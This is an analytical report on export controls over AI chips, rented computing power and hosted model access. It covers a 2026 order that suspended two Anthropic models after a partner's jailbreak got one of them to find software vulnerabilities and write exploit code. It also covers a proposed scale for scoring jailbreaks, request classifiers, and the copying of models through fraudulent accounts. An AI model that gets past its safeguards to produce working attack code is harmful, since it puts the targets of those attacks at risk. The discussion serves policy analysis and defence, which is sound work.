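The rule also restricts exports by destination, regardless of who will use the chips. Exporters now need a licence for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement is not a general ban, as Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) points out. Holland & Knight report a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only pre-approved entities, but BIS's summary of the rule names only the other five countries.

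Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the supplier reports every month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, and is due on the first business day of the following month. This should give BIS better data than customs records. Under this exemption, an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one under section 744.24 if the site will serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

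BIS has also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It could put foreign companies and individuals involved in the evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. BIS's summary does not define toleration or mention how a government could have such measures lifted. This vagueness may help BIS in negotiations and push governments to write their own rules. But it makes it hard for a country to tell whether it has done enough, and could let Washington use the same threat in an unrelated trade dispute.

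### What happens when access ends

Suppose a Shanghai company rents 1,000 H200s for a 100-day training run, and the provider closes its account on day 60. Training stops at once, but the company may already have copied out a partly trained model that it can finish with another provider.

BIS has no access to the provider's systems. It must persuade or compel the provider, which may be a foreign company operating abroad, through penalties, an Entity List entry or refusal of further chips. The speed of a suspension therefore depends on how much the provider needs American suppliers. A provider that orders new chips every few months will probably act on a telephone call, but one that has stopped expanding could ignore BIS for a long time.

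The presumption of knowledge has a similar weakness, because it applies when a data centre gives no answer or an inadequate one, but a false answer backed by tidy documents may satisfy the supplier. An obscure company can easily pass a check of names, as the case of New Matrix, the H200 buyer with an empty office, showed. Suppliers also ask these questions mainly when they sell chips, so they have no reason to ask about a data centre's new customer until the data centre places its next order.

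BIS could strengthen the rule by requiring operators, as a condition of each licence, to report regularly on their largest customers and who owns them. It could also check a sample of those reports against payment records. Either step would cost far less than verifying workloads, and operators already need most of the information for billing.

### Moonshot's lease and other early effects

Three days after BIS released the rule, The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million contract to use B300s in an Indonesian data centre. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) relays the report, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. The provider, a Southeast Asian neocloud, expected to start the service as early as 2027. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price, $75 million, in advance, while a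 typical deposit is about 15 per cent.

The size of the cluster is not public, but judging by the price, it was probably well above the threshold. If Moonshot paid $5 an hour per chip for three years, $150 million would rent about 1,140 B300s, or 62 million TPP. Even at $10 an hour, the cluster would come to 31 million TPP. The contract was also not protected by the 90-day period, which applies to services that were already running.

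Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the deal, and the timing is the main evidence that the rule ended it. The explanation is still plausible, because a provider in Indonesia would have needed a licence for both the chips' destination and their use. Moving the contract to Europe would have removed only the first requirement. Moonshot had discussed a cluster of 8,000 B200s there, which is 24 times the threshold.

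Other companies have acted because of the Entity List. DayOne, a data-centre landlord in Singapore, began calling its lenders on 24 November, immediately after BIS listed Megaspeed and its affiliates. It told them that it would end its contracts with a Megaspeed unit in Malaysia within 90 days, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The unit had rented 18 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 H200s if each needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. DayOne also wanted to list its shares in the United States, and would have had to cut its links to Megaspeed to win over investors.

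In February, nine months before the rule, another landlord had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites after the US inquiry began. American banks that had lent money for those sites then tightened their loan terms. Lenders and investors may therefore help with enforcement, and they can act on suspicion. They have less influence over an operator that finances itself in China.

### Legal objections and the 50 per cent test

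The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers, and then acted before Congress had granted them. BIS defends section 744.24 as a "logical extension" of controls on the chips themselves. That seems convincing for new shipments, because BIS has long required licences according to what the buyer will do with the goods. It is less convincing for a chip that has been in the same Malaysian rack since 2024, where only the remote customer has changed. Because the law exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review, a judge may not settle the question for a long time.

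Lawyers object more strongly to how BIS interprets its earlier controls. The October 2023 controls required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS states that those words always covered such an entity when it was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. It advises anyone who broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls such statements about earlier data centres contestable, and National Law Review describes them as retroactive.

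The 50 per cent test now operates beside the 12 million threshold, and the two can give different results. A data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company supplies only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the customer uses 60 per cent of the site. On BIS's reading, the chips have needed a licence since 2023. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company exceeds the threshold, although the customer uses only 10 per cent of the site. Before the rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told its data-centre customers to keep Chinese companies to 49 per cent of capacity. Following that advice would have met the older test but would not meet the new one at any large site.

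BIS can argue that "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and that renting most of a data centre to one Chinese company gives that company much of what the chip controls were meant to deny it. But BIS had twice told companies that computing services were outside the EAR, and the 2023 rule did not expressly withdraw that advice. A provider that relied on it in good faith now has a reason to stay silent, because to obtain a licence by February it has to describe its Chinese customers to BIS, which may amount to admitting that it has broken the law since 2023. BIS could get more applications, and much better information, if it promised not to penalise past rentals that a provider disclosed before the deadline.

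The rule also has a geographical gap. National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in a Virginia data centre, because those chips have never left the country. The rule does cover an American cloud company's site in Frankfurt. The gap may be less dangerous than it looks, because US authorities can act against a provider on their own soil more easily than against one in Malaysia. But BIS justifies the rule by the risk of Chinese companies training advanced models, and they could still do that training in the United States.

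Some critics oppose remote-access controls altogether. *AI Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, argued before the November rule that such bills would probably limit American innovation as well as foreign military development. The rule's threshold and its exemption for American companies in the five countries address part of this objection. Every customer still faces checks, though, because a provider has to investigate the owners of a German car maker as well as those of a Chinese laboratory to learn which ones the rule covers.

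## Controls on access to AI models

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has sent them to somebody. If it keeps the weights and only answers requests over a network, it can cut off access within minutes. The United States tried to control weights through a licence requirement but never enforced it. It first controlled hosted access in June 2026, by an order to a single company.

### The licence requirement for model weights

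In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added model weights to the control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker, the entry covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for any country. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes an exception that let companies based in the US and certain allied countries send weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. BIS also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

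The rule left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold. Withholding a model achieves little when a better one is freely available. Because of the second exclusion, the controlled category would have shrunk each time somebody published a stronger open model.

BIS also wanted to stop foreign companies from training models on rented American chips and then sending the weights to their home countries. It told American cloud providers to watch for this when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handed the model over.

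In February 2026, nine months after announcing that it would replace the 2025 framework, BIS sent a new version to the White House for review but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The entry for model weights therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule deleted it. The Vanguard USA quotes that rule as saying the 2025 framework "has never been enforced".

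The deletion probably changed little for ordinary business, because developers of closed models rarely send customers the weights. It matters more for Chinese companies that rent chips in a Virginia data centre, which the remote-access rule does not cover. Under 4E091, such a company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a sufficiently advanced closed model to China. The November rule apparently contains no equivalent requirement. The H200 licences restrict what buyers may do with weights trained on the licensed chips, but they apply only to those buyers.

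### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards were meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

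On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented.

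The legal basis is not entirely clear. Anthropic's statement refers to "national security authorities" without naming a provision. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls, he wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order therefore seems to have worked like the is-informed letter that Nvidia received about the H20.

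ECCN 4E091 would have been a poor basis for the order because it covered model weights, which Fable 5's users never received. BIS's earlier advice on software used over a network also counted against the order, unless users received controlled technology. Commerce could argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are controlled, but that would justify blocking only those answers, not the whole service. In its statement, Anthropic objected to the evidence and the standard applied but did not dispute the government's legal power.

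### The reported bypass

The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's security team had taken the finding to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026).

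According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the concern, and the government had at first supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), confirms that the report came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

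Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the models are widely available, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, also examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department had issued the order, so CAISI had no obvious reason to favour the company.

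If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did almost nothing to restrict access to the capability that Amazon had demonstrated, because a foreign user who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The order could still have prevented harm if the method had turned out to unlock much more.

### Whether a narrow bypass was enough

The government had good reasons for caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. On 12 June officials knew that somebody had bypassed part of those safeguards within three days of the launch, and they could not yet tell how much more the method could bypass. A hosted model can also be switched back on, but switching it off would not recover what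 attackers had already stolen by using it to break into a bank. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one, and had planned to detect and stop attacks that got through. It argued that suspending every model with a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company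 accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

Anthropic is right about the standard, because if every model has a narrow bypass, finding one does not help officials tell a dangerous model from a safe one. That does not mean the government should have waited, since nobody outside Anthropic could be sure on the first evening that the bypass was narrow. The government's weaker point was keeping the evidence from the people best placed to test it. If Commerce had handed over the report with the order, they could have started the comparison with other models that night.

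The 4E091 entry, still in the regulations at the time, already compared closed models with the best open ones. A similar comparison could have supplied the missing threshold in June, with officials asking whether the bypassed model gave users more than they could get elsewhere. Anthropic has since proposed something close to this. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

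- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because Anthropic described the method as little more than an ordinary request for defensive help. The scale does not yet include a threshold for suspension, and the companies drafting it would be subject to the result. A government that adopted the scale would need its own testers to do the scoring.

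The lack of written evidence also left room for suspicion. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Nothing shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but outsiders had no document that could rule it out.

### Nationality and deemed exports

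The order required Anthropic to know each user's nationality. A provider can estimate a user's location from the network address and see which country issued the payment card, but a French engineer and an American engineer in the same Boston office look identical to the provider. One business account may serve thousands of employees, and apps built on Fable 5 pass on requests from people who have never dealt with Anthropic. The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic cut off Americans too.

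The idea of restricting foreigners inside the United States comes from an older part of export law, the deemed export rule. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If a Californian chip company shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer in its own office, it has exported them to India and may need a licence. An engineer who was born in Iran but has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US permanent residents (green card holders) and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons.

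Employers can usually manage this. They know who their staff are, and they can keep a new engineer away from certain files until a licence arrives. The June order went much further in several ways:

- It covered customers as well as staff.
- It restricted use of a hosted model, although a user receives neither the source code nor the weights.
- It covered every foreign nationality, whereas the need for a deemed-export licence depends on the person's country.
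- If "foreign national" had its ordinary meaning, it also covered green-card holders, whom the EAR normally exempt.

The order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them may have helped to build. Read literally, it would also have kept them from testing repairs to Fable 5's safeguards.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that developers and their customers should consider controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people, with a serious risk of leaks and forgeries. They would not have dealt with the reported danger either, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. An order based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, as in the chip rules, would have been easier to follow, though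 it would still have missed individuals with ordinary consumer accounts.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic stopped access within about a day, far faster than BIS acted against Megaspeed. But the order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned safeguards added to Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and its users were vetted partners looking for vulnerabilities to fix.

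The defenders had a lot to lose, because Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. On 26 June, after two weeks, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing still had no access when Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day. A temporary shutdown is far easier to reverse than a chip delivery, but an authority that ignores the harm it does to defenders will probably use it too often.

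### The terms of return

The June letter, as Anthropic described it, did not specify what the company had to do to get the models back. The two sides worked that out over the following two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests from ordinary programmers more often.

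Besides the repair, Commerce obtained other commitments from Anthropic. According to Lutnick's letter, the company agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. In its post, Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to new models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and computing power for government research.

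These commitments are much closer to the original concern than the revenue share that accompanied the H20 licences. They still go beyond the fault that prompted the order, and Anthropic made them while its most advanced public model was offline. According to The AZB, Commerce also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. This gives the department a standing suspension trigger, but "circumstances change" could cover almost anything, and the publicly described terms include no measurable test of whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments.

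In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, a form of prior assessment carried out by request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models, but observers questioned how officials decided which organisations to trust. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", Gold reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government picking the customers.

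OpenAI's customers had to wait, while Anthropic's customers lost a service they had begun to rely on. Neither company had a published standard to meet beforehand.

### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers restrict access to their models long before governments intervene. They usually offer their services only in listed countries and check a customer's phone number, payment details and network address. Customers can get around these checks with a foreign card, a virtual private network or a reseller. In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test, barring companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in countries it does not serve, such as China. Its contract terms therefore exclude a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, much as the chip rules do by law. Like the Affiliates Rule, the test depends on accurate ownership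 records.

The most capable versions go to fewer people. When Anthropic updated both models in September 2026, it made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This is a private version of licensing, in which the developer assesses a small number of users before giving them a powerful tool and can withdraw it afterwards.

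For everyone else, access depends on classifiers that check each request. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a wider margin makes harmful ones less likely to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A blocked request is weak evidence against its sender. Suppose that users send 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the rest. It would block 990 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of blocked requests would be harmful. If the developer closed accounts after a single block, nearly all the closed accounts would belong to innocent users.

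Developers look for patterns of misuse, such as an account that rephrases the same forbidden question hundreds of times, and to do that they have to keep records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can study jailbreaks, and admits that the policy is a real drawback with customers. A hospital or a law firm, for example, may not want its documents stored with a supplier. But the records give the developer direct evidence of use, which chip inspectors almost never have. A developer that finds misuse can close the account at once, though the user may open another under a different name.

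### Copying a model through its outputs

A user who cannot obtain the weights can still copy some of what a model does. The technique is called distillation. The copier sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model on the pairs. Training adjusts the new model to reduce

loss = −log *P*(recorded answer | question)

where *P* is the probability that the new model gives to the recorded answer. As the loss falls, the new model becomes more likely to answer as the stronger one did, including on similar questions that it has not seen.

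Training a model on another model's answers can be cheap. In 2023 a Stanford group turned a small model from Meta into a passable chatbot called Alpaca, using about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated for less than $500. Commercial efforts are much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary customer's. If an answer averaged 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) and cost $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $400,000 in total.

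Copiers can also collect data quickly. If 24,000 accounts each sent 200 requests a day, they would collect 14.4 million exchanges in the three days between the release of Fable 5 and the June order. They would collect as many examples as Alpaca needed in about 16 minutes. There is no sign that anybody did this to Fable 5, but a later cut-off might achieve little against a prepared copier, who would keep everything already collected.

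Anyone copying a model by distillation needs a reasonably strong model of their own and enough chips to train it, so controls on chips and rented computing power also make copying harder. The copy mainly learns to give the kinds of answers it is trained on, and Fable 5's classifiers block most answers about attacking software. A copy made from Fable 5 would therefore probably lack much of Mythos 5's skill at hacking, although it might become better at programming in general, which helps with finding vulnerabilities.

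Ending hosted access works best against harm that depends on continued use, such as an attack that needs the model's help at each step. It works less well against a rival laboratory, which needs the model only until it has enough answers to train its own. To stop the laboratory, a developer has to recognise linked accounts as they open or within their first hours, from shared payment details or similar prompts. A government order is unlikely to arrive that quickly.

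## How allied and partner countries control chips and computing power

The US government can withdraw a licence or order a developer to close off a model because it has power over American suppliers. But much of the AI supply chain lies outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea make the chips, and data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf rent them out. These countries have their own export laws, and a US suspension achieves less if companies there keep supplying what it cuts off.

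| Jurisdiction | What it controls | Assessment before export | Stopping an export already allowed | Remote access | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment, parts and software | Case by case | Revocation for false data, breach of conditions, or foreign and security policy | No specific rule | End-use statements and licence conditions |
| EU | Listed goods, and unlisted goods by notice | By national authorities, on common criteria | Annulment, suspension, modification or revocation, with no fixed grounds | No specific rule | Exporters' compliance programmes |
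| Japan | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and unlisted goods by use and user | Individual licences for China | Changed conditions, and short licences | No specific rule | Inspections of exporters |
| UK | Listed goods and technology | Single licences individually, open licences by type of trade | Amendment, suspension or revocation by notice | No specific rule | Audits of exporters |
| Taiwan | Strategic goods, and sales to listed buyers | Permit | Adding the buyer to the list | No specific rule | Customs and the trade authority |
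| South Korea | Strategic goods and "national core technologies" | Permit | Revocation for fraud or a change in international security | No specific rule | Customs and the trade ministry |
| Malaysia | US AI chips leaving or passing through | Permit, with 30 days' notice | Mainly through the US licence | No specific rule | Customs |
| Singapore | Goods on internationally agreed lists | Permit | Mainly through the US licence | No specific rule | Customs and police |
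| UAE | Goods on its own list, and US chips under agreed terms | US vetting of the operator | Through the US licence | Covered by the US terms | Security and reporting requirements |

The remote-access column is nearly empty because, as BIS reasoned in 2009, renting out a chip sends no goods, software or technology abroad.

### The Netherlands and the ASML licence

In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML from exporting its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers instead bought ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which needed no Dutch licence at the time, and used them to make AI chips for Huawei.

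The Netherlands closed part of this gap on 1 September 2023 with an order in the government gazette, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It requires a licence for deep ultraviolet machines that meet two technical tests. The first concerns the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

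Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. ASML's immersion machines, which send the light through a film of water, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres, under the order's limit of 45. The other test is overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up each new layer with the one below. Machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better needed a licence, so this test separated ASML's newer immersion models from its older ones.

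The applicant names the end user and the final destination, and officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The ministry said it needed to assess exports in advance to know who would use the machines and for what, since the chips could go into advanced weapons. It expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards. That is few enough for officials to examine each one closely, which BIS can't do with its 30,500 applications. Exporters can also submit a trial application to find out whether they are likely to get a licence, according to a form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority.

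The Dutch minister may withdraw a licence if the applicant gave false or incomplete data, if the holder broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. The order introduces these grounds with the words "in any event", so others may be possible. The policy ground is almost as broad as BIS's power to revoke. But Dutch administrative law gives the exporter six weeks to object and then access to a court, which an American exporter largely lacks.

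ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January 2024, announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023. The company said this affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its 2023 results. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) reported that each machine cost €80 million to €90 million and that, according to Bloomberg, the government had acted under US pressure.

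The revocation probably brought the cut-off forward by only a few weeks, because Chinese customers had already been advised not to expect licences for the two models from 1 January 2024 (ThePrint, 2024). It stopped machines that were waiting for delivery but did not affect those already running in Chinese factories.

A member of the lower house asked the trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, what had changed since the government granted the licence (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk*, 2024). He declined to discuss individual licences, but said that one licence can cover several shipments and that the government can revise an earlier assessment. Asked whether the Americans had requested the revocation, he said he did not comment on talks with allies. Nothing in ASML's statement suggests false data or a broken condition, so the government most likely relied on the policy ground.

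Dutch officials have usually kept existing licences in force when they tightened the rules. When the government added more equipment in April 2025, existing licences stayed under the earlier rules (Staatscourant, 2025). When part of the Dutch list moved to the EU list that November, Customs converted the affected licences for the rest of their term. The government departed from this practice when it withdrew part of ASML's licence.

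### Who licenses the older machines

ASML's older immersion models raised the question of whether the US or Dutch government should license their export. Under the EAR, the United States claims control over certain foreign-made lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, even if they contain very little American technology. The claim does not apply if the country they are exported from controls them itself.

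In September 2024 the Dutch government widened its export licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment. It stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would assess each application separately and that the measure was not a ban. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export its NXT:1970i and 1980i machines. The Dutch government regained these licensing decisions by adopting a control that the United States wanted.

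The Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection equipment to its export controls in April 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025) contains the current national list, which covers immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, software for them, and equipment designed to let a controlled machine process at least 1 per cent more wafers per hour.

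Control over upgrades matters because China already has more than 300 ASML systems, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which describes servicing as the remaining lever. The machines that ASML shipped before September 2023 had no export licence, so the Dutch government has none to revoke. It can still refuse licences for specially designed parts and software if the machine is of a listed type. A refusal could cut a factory's output within months, as with the chip plants that lost validated end-user status, although the factory could stockpile parts if it expected the refusal.

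### The European Union

The Dutch order rests on Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's law on goods with both civilian and military uses. National authorities grant the licences, which are valid throughout the EU. They must consider the intended end use and the risk of diversion, among other things. An individual licence normally lasts up to two years, half the usual American term, so officials review the buyer again sooner than their American counterparts.

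An authority can require a licence for goods that are not on the EU list by notifying the exporter, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. It may do this if the goods could be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use has to report it.

The military ground may not apply to China. The Regulation defines an embargo as one imposed by a formal decision or common position of the Council, by the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration, and it is doubtful whether that meets the definition. If it doesn't, an authority would need another ground, such as a national list, to stop an unlisted item from reaching a Chinese military laboratory.

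Article 16(1) lets an authority "annul, suspend, modify or revoke" a licence it has granted. Annulment usually cancels a licence retroactively, while revocation ends it only from then on. The article doesn't list grounds for these steps, so national law has to supply them, as the Dutch order does. The authority must tell the other member states and the Commission about its decision and, at the end of a suspension, send the other states its final assessment. A suspension under EU law is therefore a pause while the authority reassesses the licence, unlike an Entity List entry, which has no end date.

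Other member states have more say before a licence is granted than afterwards. If the goods are in another member state, that state can block the licence by objecting within 10 working days. Once the licence has been granted, a state that fears for its essential security can request a suspension, but this leads only to non-binding talks. Customs officers who have grounds for suspicion can hold a shipment while they consult the licensing authority. They must release the goods if the authority stands by its licence or does not reply within 10 working days (30 in exceptional cases).

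National lists also leave gaps inside the EU, because goods generally move freely between member states. Another state can enforce the Dutch list only after its own authority has warned the exporter about a use that threatens public security or human rights. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, adopted in September 2025, closed these gaps for many items by putting them on the common EU list. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, it was the first update to include items that the international export-control groups had not agreed. Those groups decide by consensus, and Russia belongs to the main one, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The new entries include lithography equipment and some advanced computing chips. ASML's more precise immersion machines moved to the EU list, while the older ones remain only on the Dutch list.

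The Commission can also withdraw a standing export permission for a whole country. In 2022 it removed Russia from the EU's general export authorisations, which let any exporter ship certain goods without applying for an individual licence, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*.

None of this clearly covers a European data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company, an arrangement Moonshot once considered. An authority might try to apply the rules on technical assistance, which the Regulation defines to include "any other technical service". The authority would first have to warn the provider, and would have to show a link to weapons or to a military use in an embargoed country. Training an ordinary commercial model would not establish that link.

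### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, a few weeks before the Dutch order took effect. Like the Dutch, it named no country, but exporters need an individual licence for each sale to China, while they can use bulk licences for 42 friendly countries and regions.

Japan controls exports of unlisted goods based on their use and user. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction or that the buyer develops such weapons, or if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry tells it to. For conventional weapons, exporters selling to countries not under a UN arms embargo, such as China, used to need a licence only when the ministry notified them. Since October 2025 they have had to check the use and user themselves for certain sensitive goods. The ministry can now also notify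 an exporter that it needs a licence to sell to a friendly country if officials suspect that the goods will be sent on elsewhere.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government attach conditions to a licence and change them later. An individual licence normally lasts only six months. If the Thai operator from the first section bought its five lots of chips under these licences, one lot every two months, the supplier would need a second licence for the last lots. Before granting it, officials would learn about the Shanghai tenant, or at least have a reason to ask.

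In Britain, exporters apply for single licences, which usually last two years and cover shipments to a named recipient, or open licences, which last longer and cover many shipments. The Export Control Order 2008 allows the government to amend, suspend or revoke either kind by notice. Inspectors audit companies that use open licences, mainly by examining their records in Britain, so they learn more about the exporter than about the foreign buyer.

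In April 2024, the UK introduced a national list that added controls on some semiconductor and quantum technologies. The UK also counts opening controlled technology on a British server from abroad as an export. That would cover a chip design or controlled source code, but not a foreign customer who rents computing power and uploads its own data, so Britain has no counterpart to the American threshold of 12 million TPP.

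### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan requires permits for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations from several countries to its list of restricted buyers, including Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and their subsidiaries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to sell them controlled goods. Like the US Entity List, Taiwan's list names companies individually, so a new front company can escape it until officials add the name.

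Taiwan has also used chip controls in a diplomatic dispute that had little to do with Washington's concerns about China. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. It suspended the restrictions within two days.

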